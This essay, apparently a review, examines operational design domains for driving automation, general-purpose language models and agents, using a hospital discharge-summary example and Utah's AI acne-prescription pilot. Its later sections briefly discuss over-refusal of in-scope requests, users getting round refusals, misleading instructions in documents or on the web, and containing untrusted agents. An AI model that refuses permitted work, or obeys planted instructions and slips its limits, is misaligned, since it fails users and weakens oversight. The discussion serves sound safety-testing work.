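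The drivers who received corrections learned a lot. Their average score on adaptive cruise control rose from 62% to 91%, while the score of the group with only the video rose from 70% to 82%. But when the drivers then had to switch the features off at their limits in a simulator, all three groups made the right decision 68 to 72% of the time.

Drivers' accuracy varied widely between conditions. They responded correctly to heavy traffic 98% of the time, but to faded lane lines only 48% of the time and to a dark tunnel 43%. Drivers also made the opposite mistake, as 42% did not leave the highway system on for a motorway curve that it could handle.

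Even drivers who decided correctly often acted late. They took 10.5 seconds on average to switch a feature off after the limit appeared, and a car at 55 miles an hour travels about 260 metres in that time.

These results may understate what training can do. Zhang and colleagues programmed the features to keep working beyond their limits, so a driver who left lane-keeping on over faded lines saw it steer correctly and had little reason to intervene. The first experiment also had no untrained group, so it can compare kinds of training with each other but not with no training. In the second experiment, drivers learned more in a real car than from a video, but no kind of training led to significantly better decisions about switching the features off.

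The results might differ from those of the Japanese drivers because the two groups had to learn different things. Matsuo and colleagues taught two numerical limits repeatedly, while Zhang and colleagues taught many limits, several of them vague, for three features. Drivers can apply a limit like "thick fog" much more easily when they have just seen from the car's behavior how thick the fog has to be. If this explanation is right, an ODD with a few measurable limits would help users more than a complete one they can't remember.

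### Knowledge and use on the road

Before training, the drivers in the first AAA experiment correctly answered 80% of the questions about lane-keeping, 69% of those about adaptive cruise control and 63% of those about the highway system. The questions on limits were true or false, so drivers could get about half of them right by guessing. Most of these drivers had never used the highway system, and owners may know more.

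A simple display can help drivers understand their own duties. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding* (2025), drivers answered questions about these duties correctly 82.5% of the time with no display and 94.4% of the time with an icon and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel". The display did not affect their trust in the system, so a rise in trust is a poor measure of whether drivers have learned the system's limits.

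Trust also changes with experience. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that when the risk was high, people in a simulated Level 3 car trusted it less, watched it more and took over more often. After a failure, their trust fell at once but later recovered fully. This recovery is reasonable if the failure was a rare accident, but if the car had reached a permanent limit, such as being unable to drive in dense fog, drivers would need to remember that limit even after their general trust returned.

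Researchers who observed drivers on public roads have also seen them misunderstand systems' limits and use them outside the ODD. This shows that the problem exists outside simulators, but not how often it occurs. Crash investigations don't show this either, because they leave out trips outside the ODD that ended safely. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know when drivers switched a system on, and the road and weather conditions at the time, across thousands of privately owned cars.

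Drivers may often need their knowledge of a system's limits. Zhang and colleagues cite AAA's 2022 road tests, in which five Level 2 systems left their lane, failed to slow down or made some other error about once every 8 miles. At that rate, a driver who caught 99% of errors would still miss about one every 800 miles.

None of these experiments measured crashes on real roads, and they were far too small to do so. Suppose an average motorist drives 12,500 miles a year and has 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. Researchers would then need to follow about 8,600 trained and 8,600 untrained drivers for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes. They would need more if drivers used the automation for only part of their trips.

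### The people who write the limits

Engineers also disagree about what belongs in an ODD. *Setting AI in context* draws on interviews with 13 people, including seven at two car-parts suppliers and four at three carmakers. All 13 accepted SAE's definition but said there was no standard format for applying it. ISO 34503 has since provided one for road vehicles.

Interviewees also raised problems that a common format does not solve. Most considered SAE's definition incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the state of the vehicle's own sensors. They also wanted the ODD to cover driver behaviour, for example by specifying whether the system can operate with a drunk or distracted driver. China's voluntary standard later added both the vehicle and its occupants. Interviewees also complained about phrases like "good weather conditions", which two teams can interpret differently.

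The interviewees described two opposite ways of working. One starts with the intended use and then explores the conditions in which that use takes place. The other starts with a provisional ODD, derives uses from it and adjusts both until they fit. Either can work, but engineers sometimes treat guesses about the conditions as facts because nobody recorded them as guesses. The developers who build a function often don't help define its operating conditions, although they may know best what the technology can do.

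Uncertainty can also make an ODD too narrow. Developers start with strict limits and prove that each small extension is safe before making it. This is sensible, but interviewees complained that it can prolong development and produce overly cautious systems.

Engineers also have difficulty turning an ODD into data and monitors. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners and identified 17 difficulties. Six of the ten said their requirements lacked a measure of variety or a criterion for completeness. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow, which a list of conditions alone does not specify.

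Five interviewees had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and where to set its threshold. Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not trace the cause of an error. In one case, this was because a supplier would not reveal how its model worked. Monitors also use some of the limited computing power that a car's other software needs, and a second check can reject correct detections.

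These two studies are useful for finding problems but not for estimating how common they are. The researchers chose interviewees for their variety, so a figure like "six of ten" is weak evidence about the whole industry. The studies also share two researchers, Heyn and Knauss, and both rely heavily on the car industry, so they are not fully independent. They show that experienced engineers struggle to write a well-defined ODD, but not that the engineers' systems fail more often as a result.

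### Four ways to establish trust

Other industries rely on different kinds of evidence. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking, aviation and telecommunications in March and April 2026. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else, but they differed in how they establish this.

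| Approach | Basis for trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Acceptable results in use | An aviation firm measures the outcomes of its crew schedules | Feedback may come too late |
| Engineering | Staged tests and risk analysis | A consultant divides an underwater vehicle's mission into some 250 parts | Methods for AI are unfinished |
| Statistical | Results within agreed margins | A defence firm accepts varied wording if the facts are correct | Customers struggle to define the margins |
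| Containment | Safeguards around an untrusted model | A government platform never shows its model raw personal data | The extra architecture is expensive |

The interviews covered the use of generative AI in building software and running systems, not ODDs. But containment resembles enforcing an ODD, because in both cases people rely on what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. Engineers can also combine the four approaches. For example, they could test a system inside its ODD, block its use elsewhere and then monitor the results.

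The consultant on underwater vehicles recalled that engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. During a trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown, which worked. The earlier test results no longer applied to what the vehicle was doing. This single recollection illustrates the danger of skipping tests but doesn't show how common the problem is.

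### Informing users or enforcing limits

People who want the system to enforce its limits can point to the trained drivers who still made wrong decisions about 30% of the time. Khastgir and colleagues themselves say it is well known that users don't read manuals, and Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers forgot their training after a few handovers. Informing users can also become an excuse for selling a poor product. In the simulator, the briefing doubled trust in a system that failed at four hazards out of five, and 8 of the 21 people who heard it still crashed. Khastgir and colleagues warn that a very weak system with a long explanation is not an appropriate solution.

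Users should be informed of the limits because enforcement can fail too. A car can enforce only the limits it can detect, and its monitor will sometimes miss that the car has left its operational design domain. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that using a monitor to make an unsafe model acceptable only moves the safety problem to the monitor, and that safety should come from both. People also need to know the limits so they can plan. A commuter whose car won't drive itself in snow would want to know this before moving to the mountains.

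A rough calculation shows the combined effect of the two measures. Suppose cars reach a limit 10,000 times and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these events. If drivers in the missed events crash as often as those who heard only "Take over!", there will be about 47 crashes. If they crash as often as those who heard explanations, there will be about 7. With a monitor that misses only 1 in 1,000, there would be about 5 crashes without explanations and fewer than one with them. This assumes that the simulator results hold on real roads and that drivers never crash when warned.

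How much users should have to know about a system's limits also depends on their role. A Level 4 taxi has to enforce its own limits, because its passengers may be asleep or have no steering wheel. Level 2 and Level 3 drivers are part of the fallback, so they need to know some of the limits even if the car enforces them well. But there is little reason to make them remember a limit that the car can easily check, such as the type of road.

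The hardest cases are conditions that a car cannot detect reliably and that drivers don't respond to in time, because neither warnings nor training is a dependable safeguard there. Faded lane lines may be one such condition, since fewer than half of the trained drivers switched lane-keeping off when they saw them. Most interviewees in *Setting AI in context* wanted engineers to describe a region beyond the ODD where performance is worse but still safe. Designing a system with such a region would give the monitor and the driver more time to detect that the system had crossed a limit.

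## General-purpose models and agents: can their domain be stated?

In driving, most limits refer to something a sensor can measure, though a few, such as faded lane lines, are hard to measure. For a general-purpose language model, most limits are of this harder kind. The model accepts any text, and people may use it for tasks as different as drafting a contract and explaining a blood test, so its makers have no obvious equivalent of a speed limit. Some researchers argue that this makes an ODD more necessary.

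### One assessment for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable to evaluate until someone defines where it will operate. Safety engineers assess risk by identifying hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rating each one by its probability and severity. Both ratings depend on how people use the system. An invented date, for example, does little damage in a short story but could do a lot in a medical record. A model with thousands of possible uses has more hazards than anyone could work through.

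She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle.

This is a convincing objection to calling a model safe in general, but a developer can still learn something about a model before anyone chooses a use for it. For example, the developer can measure how often the model invents dates in many kinds of text, and a hospital can then work out how much harm an invented date would do there. Khlaaf accepts that some risks occur in many domains, but points out that their sources and consequences differ.

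### Conditions of use, or people at risk

Khlaaf's ODD for AI systems has five categories, each with a list of subcategories. Assessors choose an application and then go through the other four categories, looking for hazards that arise from their interaction.

| Category | Examples | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Law, human health | The conditions of use |
| Users | End users, people who label training data | Who is involved, and sometimes who may suffer harm |
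| Vector | Training data, sensors, interfaces | Where in the system a hazard arises |
| Protected characteristics | Race, disability, pregnancy | Who may suffer harm |
| Assets | Data, money, staff | What the organisation may lose |

One of Khlaaf's examples is a neural network that detects skin cancer in photographs. The hazard is that the training data don't properly represent some groups of people, and using the classifier on non-white skin triggers it. The application is human health, the user is an end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The potential effect is that the classifier mistakes a cancer for something benign. Khlaaf rates the risk 2B, where 2 means "critical" on a severity scale from 1 (worst) to 4, and B means "probable" on a frequency scale from A (most frequent) to E. The paper doesn't cover methods for estimating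 likelihood, so the B only illustrates the format.

The categories are useful for finding this hazard, because an assessor who reaches "race" has to ask whether the classifier works equally well for everyone. They are less useful for drawing a boundary, because the condition that separates safe from dangerous use is the patient's skin tone, which appears under the trigger rather than any of the five categories. Race is a poor substitute, since two patients of the same recorded race can have very different skin tones. A program could estimate skin tone from the photograph and compare it with a limit.

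Another of Khlaaf's examples is the mental distress that people suffer from labeling toxic text to train a model. This is even further from an operating condition, because the harm happens before anyone deploys the system, so no runtime monitor could detect it.

Even with the application fixed, the method leaves about 36,000 combinations, because the other four lists have, by a rough count, 16, 17, 19 and 7 entries. Many make no sense, but assessors still need a way to choose among the rest.

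Khlaaf's framework is therefore better understood as a method for finding hazards than as an ODD in SAE's sense. She invites organisations to add categories that suit their field, so a hospital could add skin tone, image quality and the patient's age. It would also have to decide what to do about the limits it found. Restricting the classifier to light skin would reduce the number of cancers it misses, but patients with dark skin would get no help from it.

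### Two broader frameworks

Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat defining the ODD and ensuring data quality as the two main steps towards an AI system that people can audit and for which someone can be held accountable. Their ODD covers the physical and digital environment, location, data sources, types of user interaction, tasks, data management, technical constraints and regulations.

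Most of these are closer to operating conditions than Khlaaf's categories are, but the list also includes requirements on the system itself. If a chatbot must reply within two seconds and takes five, it has failed to meet a requirement, but its surroundings haven't changed. Counting such failures as ODD exits would be circular, like defining an ODD as the region where a system is safe.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also want a system to warn the user, or decline to answer, when an input is very different from its training data. This is difficult for an organisation that rents a language model, because it usually can't inspect the training data. They add that a system should detect when changes in the world have made its training data untrustworthy, which matters especially in finance. After a banking crisis, for instance, loan applications may look the same as before even though the applicants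 are much less likely to repay.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps, often with tools such as databases or simulators. It places the ODD under robustness and reliability. Following ISO 21448, it calls for engineers to define the domain, detect when the system leaves it and trigger a safe fallback. It lists both ODD exits and the accumulation of errors as types of failure.

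Agents are harder to make reliable than systems that answer one question at a time because their errors can accumulate across steps. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, makes its mistakes independently and never corrects them, it will complete a 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). An agent's ODD might therefore need to limit task length as well as subject matter.

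Both works provide fairly weak evidence about the effect of an ODD. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe their work as an overview and position paper. Al-Refai and colleagues rate types of agent as low, medium or high on five aspects of trustworthiness, but these ratings are qualitative judgements rather than failure rates measured with and without an ODD.

### A domain for discharge summaries

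Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, in which hospital doctors tell a patient's family doctor what happened and what should happen next. The model's ODD might include the following limits.

| Attribute | Limit | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft a summary for a doctor to edit and sign | Whether the text goes only into a draft | Whether the draft contains new medical advice |
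| Patients | Adults going home after 1 to 14 days on two general wards | Age, ward, dates and destination | Whether the patient is really ready to leave |
| Users | Doctors who work on those wards | Login and role | Whether the doctor knows the patient well enough to check the draft |
| Language | Notes in English | The main language of each note | What an ambiguous abbreviation means |
| Inputs | Typed notes, test results and a signed medication list, but no scans | File types, length and missing documents | Whether the notes are correct and consistent |
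| Tools | Read one patient's record and write one draft | Every request to open or change a file | Whether the permissions suit the task |

The *exit conditions* could be a missing medication list, notes that contradict each other, or a doctor asking the model which treatment to choose. Software can detect a missing list with near certainty, but the other two conditions depend on what the text means. The *fallback* is to withhold the draft, give the reason, and leave the doctor to write the summary.

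In this example, software can reliably check where a text came from, who asked for it and what the system may change. It is much worse at checking whether the text is true. Suppose a doctor accidentally pastes a paragraph about one patient into another's notes. The second patient is an adult on the right ward, the notes are in English and the medication list is signed, so every limit that software can check still holds. The model may write a fluent summary of an operation that this patient never had.

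The hospital can replace some judgements with automated checks. A program could compare every drug and dose in the draft with the signed medication list and highlight any that differ. This would catch an invented dose, but not a drug that somebody added to the list by mistake.

Khlaaf distinguishes system requirements, which describe what people want from a system, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it can do. For a summary of a hospital stay, a system requirement might be that it covers the whole stay, and a safety requirement might be that it never states a dose that is not in the record. A draft can meet the first and violate the second even when every condition in the ODD holds, so the hospital needs both kinds of requirement as well as the ODD.

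The fallback is safer than most fallbacks in driving because a summary can often wait an hour for the doctor, while a car on a motorway may have only seconds to respond. But the doctor's review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If 1 draft in 50 contains a serious error and doctors catch 80% of these, 1 signed summary in 250 will contain one. If doctors grow used to good drafts and catch only half, the figure rises to 1 in 100, even though the model and the ODD haven't changed.

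### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a real medical system with a much narrower task. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state approved Nolla Health's AI to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026.

An AI system prescribes acne medicine only to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, then uses the score and medical history to choose from eight topical medicines. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the agreement excludes oral drugs and that patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system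 don't qualify. Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who don't get the results they want go to a clinician.

The most important limit is on the system's output. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla says its system can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. The system cannot prescribe an opioid, however unusual the photograph, but it can still choose the wrong cream or fail to refer someone whose spot is not acne.

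The state reduces physician oversight in stages. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For roughly the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them all afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample of at least 10%, monthly according to HealthDay but weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two conditions for moving to the next stage. The physicians must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app must not miss any "hard stop", a case it should pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. The agreement rate mostly measures performance inside the domain, while the hard-stop condition measures how well the app detects cases outside it.

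A hundred patients are too few for a strong conclusion about either. If physicians would agree with the app only 90% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 prescriptions. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would have about a 21% chance of getting fewer than 95 agreements.

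The evidence on hard stops is even weaker, because it comes only from patients who should be stopped. If 10 of the first 100 patients should be stopped and the app catches all 10, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 26%. Reviewers could reduce this uncertainty by adding invented patients who should not qualify. They would also need to include some whose forms contain errors, because if a patient leaves out a pregnancy, the app and the physician may both approve the prescription, and the case will count as an agreement.

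In the last stage, physicians may take a long time to find a rare error. If 1 prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong and they check a random 10%, Nolla would need to issue about 30,000 prescriptions before the physicians had a 95% chance of seeing such an error. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which can reveal harmful errors sooner.

Utah's agreement gives the company a reason to respect the limits, which a user manual would not. The state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules, but only for the service described in the agreement. According to Holland & Knight, the state can still take enforcement action against any conduct outside those terms, and the agreement does not protect the company from liability for harm.

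Utah has also narrowed a domain in response to criticism. In an earlier pilot, it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans. HealthDay reports that the state's medical licensing board protested that it had not been consulted and that the pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list of those the AI could renew.

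Nolla's adviser hopes to extend the acne service to patients aged 13 and over, and told KSL that the company is exploring birth control. The results for adults with acne would be weak evidence for either. Birth control would involve different drugs, different exclusions and more serious side effects. Nolla's chief executive argues that the most likely side effects of its acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, which makes the pilot a relatively easy case. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools can meet the standards for practising medicine on their own.

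Even a year without harm would not show how much the stated limits had contributed. Utah has no comparison group in which an AI prescribes without those limits, and the low risk of the drugs might explain most of the result.

### Inputs without units

One objection to ODDs for language models is that text lacks measurable boundaries. An ODD for an image model can limit how far a photograph is tilted to 30 degrees, but there is no comparable measure of how close a question is to a request for medical advice. Someone who asks "Is it normal to feel dizzy on this drug?" may want information, or may want the model to decide whether they should stop taking it.

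A hospital can at least measure how vague the boundary is by asking two clinicians to label 500 real requests as inside or outside the ODD. If they disagree on 75 (15%), no automatic classifier can agree with both of them on those requests, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 92.5%. The hospital could then rewrite the definition, add examples of difficult cases and repeat the exercise. This produces a boundary that people can apply fairly consistently, even though it isn't defined in measurable units.

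Designers can also limit a system's output instead of its input. Nolla's list of eight medicines is exact, even though faces vary endlessly. A discharge summary can't be reduced to eight options, but the drugs it lists can be restricted to those in the record. This approach works best when the system's task is to make a choice, and worst when it is to write something new.

### When the conversation changes

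People also change the task partway through. After the model drafts a summary, the doctor may ask it to shorten the text, then to explain why the patient takes warfarin, and then to say whether the patient should stop taking it. The user, patient, language and tools stay the same, but the last question is outside the stated task.

The system therefore has to check every message against the original ODD. Checking only the first message would miss the change, and comparing each message with the previous one might miss it too, because each step is small. Even if a check catches 98% of requests outside the ODD, someone who tries ten phrasings of a request has about an 18% chance of getting through, if the attempts are independent. Users who learn from each refusal may do better.

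The hospital could avoid most of this problem by replacing the chat with a button labelled "Draft summary", which lets the doctor start only the permitted task. The doctor would lose some useful functions, such as asking for a shorter version, but the hospital could add a button for that.

### Testing whether a model stays in scope

A fair test of whether a model stays within its ODD has to count refusals of in-scope requests as well as answers to out-of-scope ones, just as a test of a car's ODD monitor has to count false alarms as well as missed exits. Otherwise, a model that refused every request would pass. Doctors whose hospital model keeps refusing requests it should answer may paste their notes into an ordinary chatbot, where none of the hospital's limits apply.

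The test should concentrate on requests close to the boundary, because users will rarely make requests far outside it, such as asking a discharge assistant for a cake recipe. It should also include long conversations that drift, documents that contain misleading instructions, and users who try to get around a refusal. AI developers often call the search for harmful outputs "red teaming". Khlaaf argues that "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be more accurate, since the testers are looking for unusual inputs that make the system fail.

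Utah asks for some of this before a pilot starts. The *Regulatory Relief Process* from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires applicants to provide a demonstration version that the state can try to break. If the product includes generative AI, they must also list the test cases from their own red teaming. The state can then look for gaps in the applicant's tests, although a list of cases does not give a failure rate.

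Attackers make a failure rate harder to interpret. The operational profile describes what ordinary users do, and an attacker deliberately departs from it. Even if a model leaves its scope on only 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, an attacker who finds a request that causes this can send it every time.

### Permissions for agents

Tools widen an agent's environment. A model that can only write text affects the world through its readers, whereas an agent with web access may encounter anything published online, including instructions meant to mislead it. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that tool access makes failures more consequential, because an agent can act on incorrect reasoning.

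But tools are easier to restrict than language. The hospital's software can block a request to open another patient's record regardless of why the agent made it. Al-Refai and colleagues favour designs that treat the model as untrusted and enforce constraints outside it. They rate these designs high on four of their five aspects of trustworthiness, including safety. They rate agents that only alternate between reasoning and acting low on safety, because the safety of such agents depends mostly on their tools and surroundings.

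An agent with permission to read records and send email could send a record to the wrong person without exceeding either permission. Designers therefore have to restrict combinations of actions too, for example by letting the agent send email only to addresses already in the patient's record. Al-Refai and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation makes systems more complex and may limit flexible use of tools. These are considerable drawbacks for a company that wants an agent to handle whatever comes up.

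### Who writes the limits

The company that trains a general-purpose model usually does not decide where people use it. It can't list the wards of a hospital it doesn't know about, and an ODD broad enough for all its customers would be of little use to any of them. A natural solution is for the organisation deploying the model to write the ODD. Khlaaf wrote her framework partly for organisations that use AI but had no part in developing it.

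The hospital knows its patients, staff and records, but it knows little about how the company trained the model. The company may also replace the model after the hospital has tested it. The hospital could insist on a fixed version, or on notice of changes and time to repeat the tests. A large hospital might get these terms, but a village clinic probably couldn't. The clinic would need an ODD and test results that it could borrow from a similar clinic and check against its own patients.

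The model's maker and the deploying organisation therefore have to divide the work. The maker can publish what it tested, which languages and tasks gave poor results, and which uses it forbids, much as developers are expected to state an intended purpose under the EU's AI Act. The deploying organisation can then set narrower limits and test the whole system within them.

The main alternative is to evaluate a model's capabilities regardless of who will use it. For instance, testers might give a model the best instructions and tools they can find and check whether it can write working malware. If it can, every organisation that deploys it needs to know. If it can't, those organisations have less reason to worry about that danger, though somebody may later find a better way to use the model. Khlaaf thinks it is unproductive to assume that evaluators must first work out how to test general models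 on every conceivable task. Capability tests avoid that problem by concentrating on a few abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere.

Capability tests cannot replace an ODD for a hospital, because a model's ability to write malware does not indicate how often it leaves a drug out of a summary. The tests are still needed, because an ODD restricts only one deployment of a model. Somebody who wants malware will use the model outside the hospital's drafting tool, and if its weights are public, they can run it on their own computer with no stated limits.
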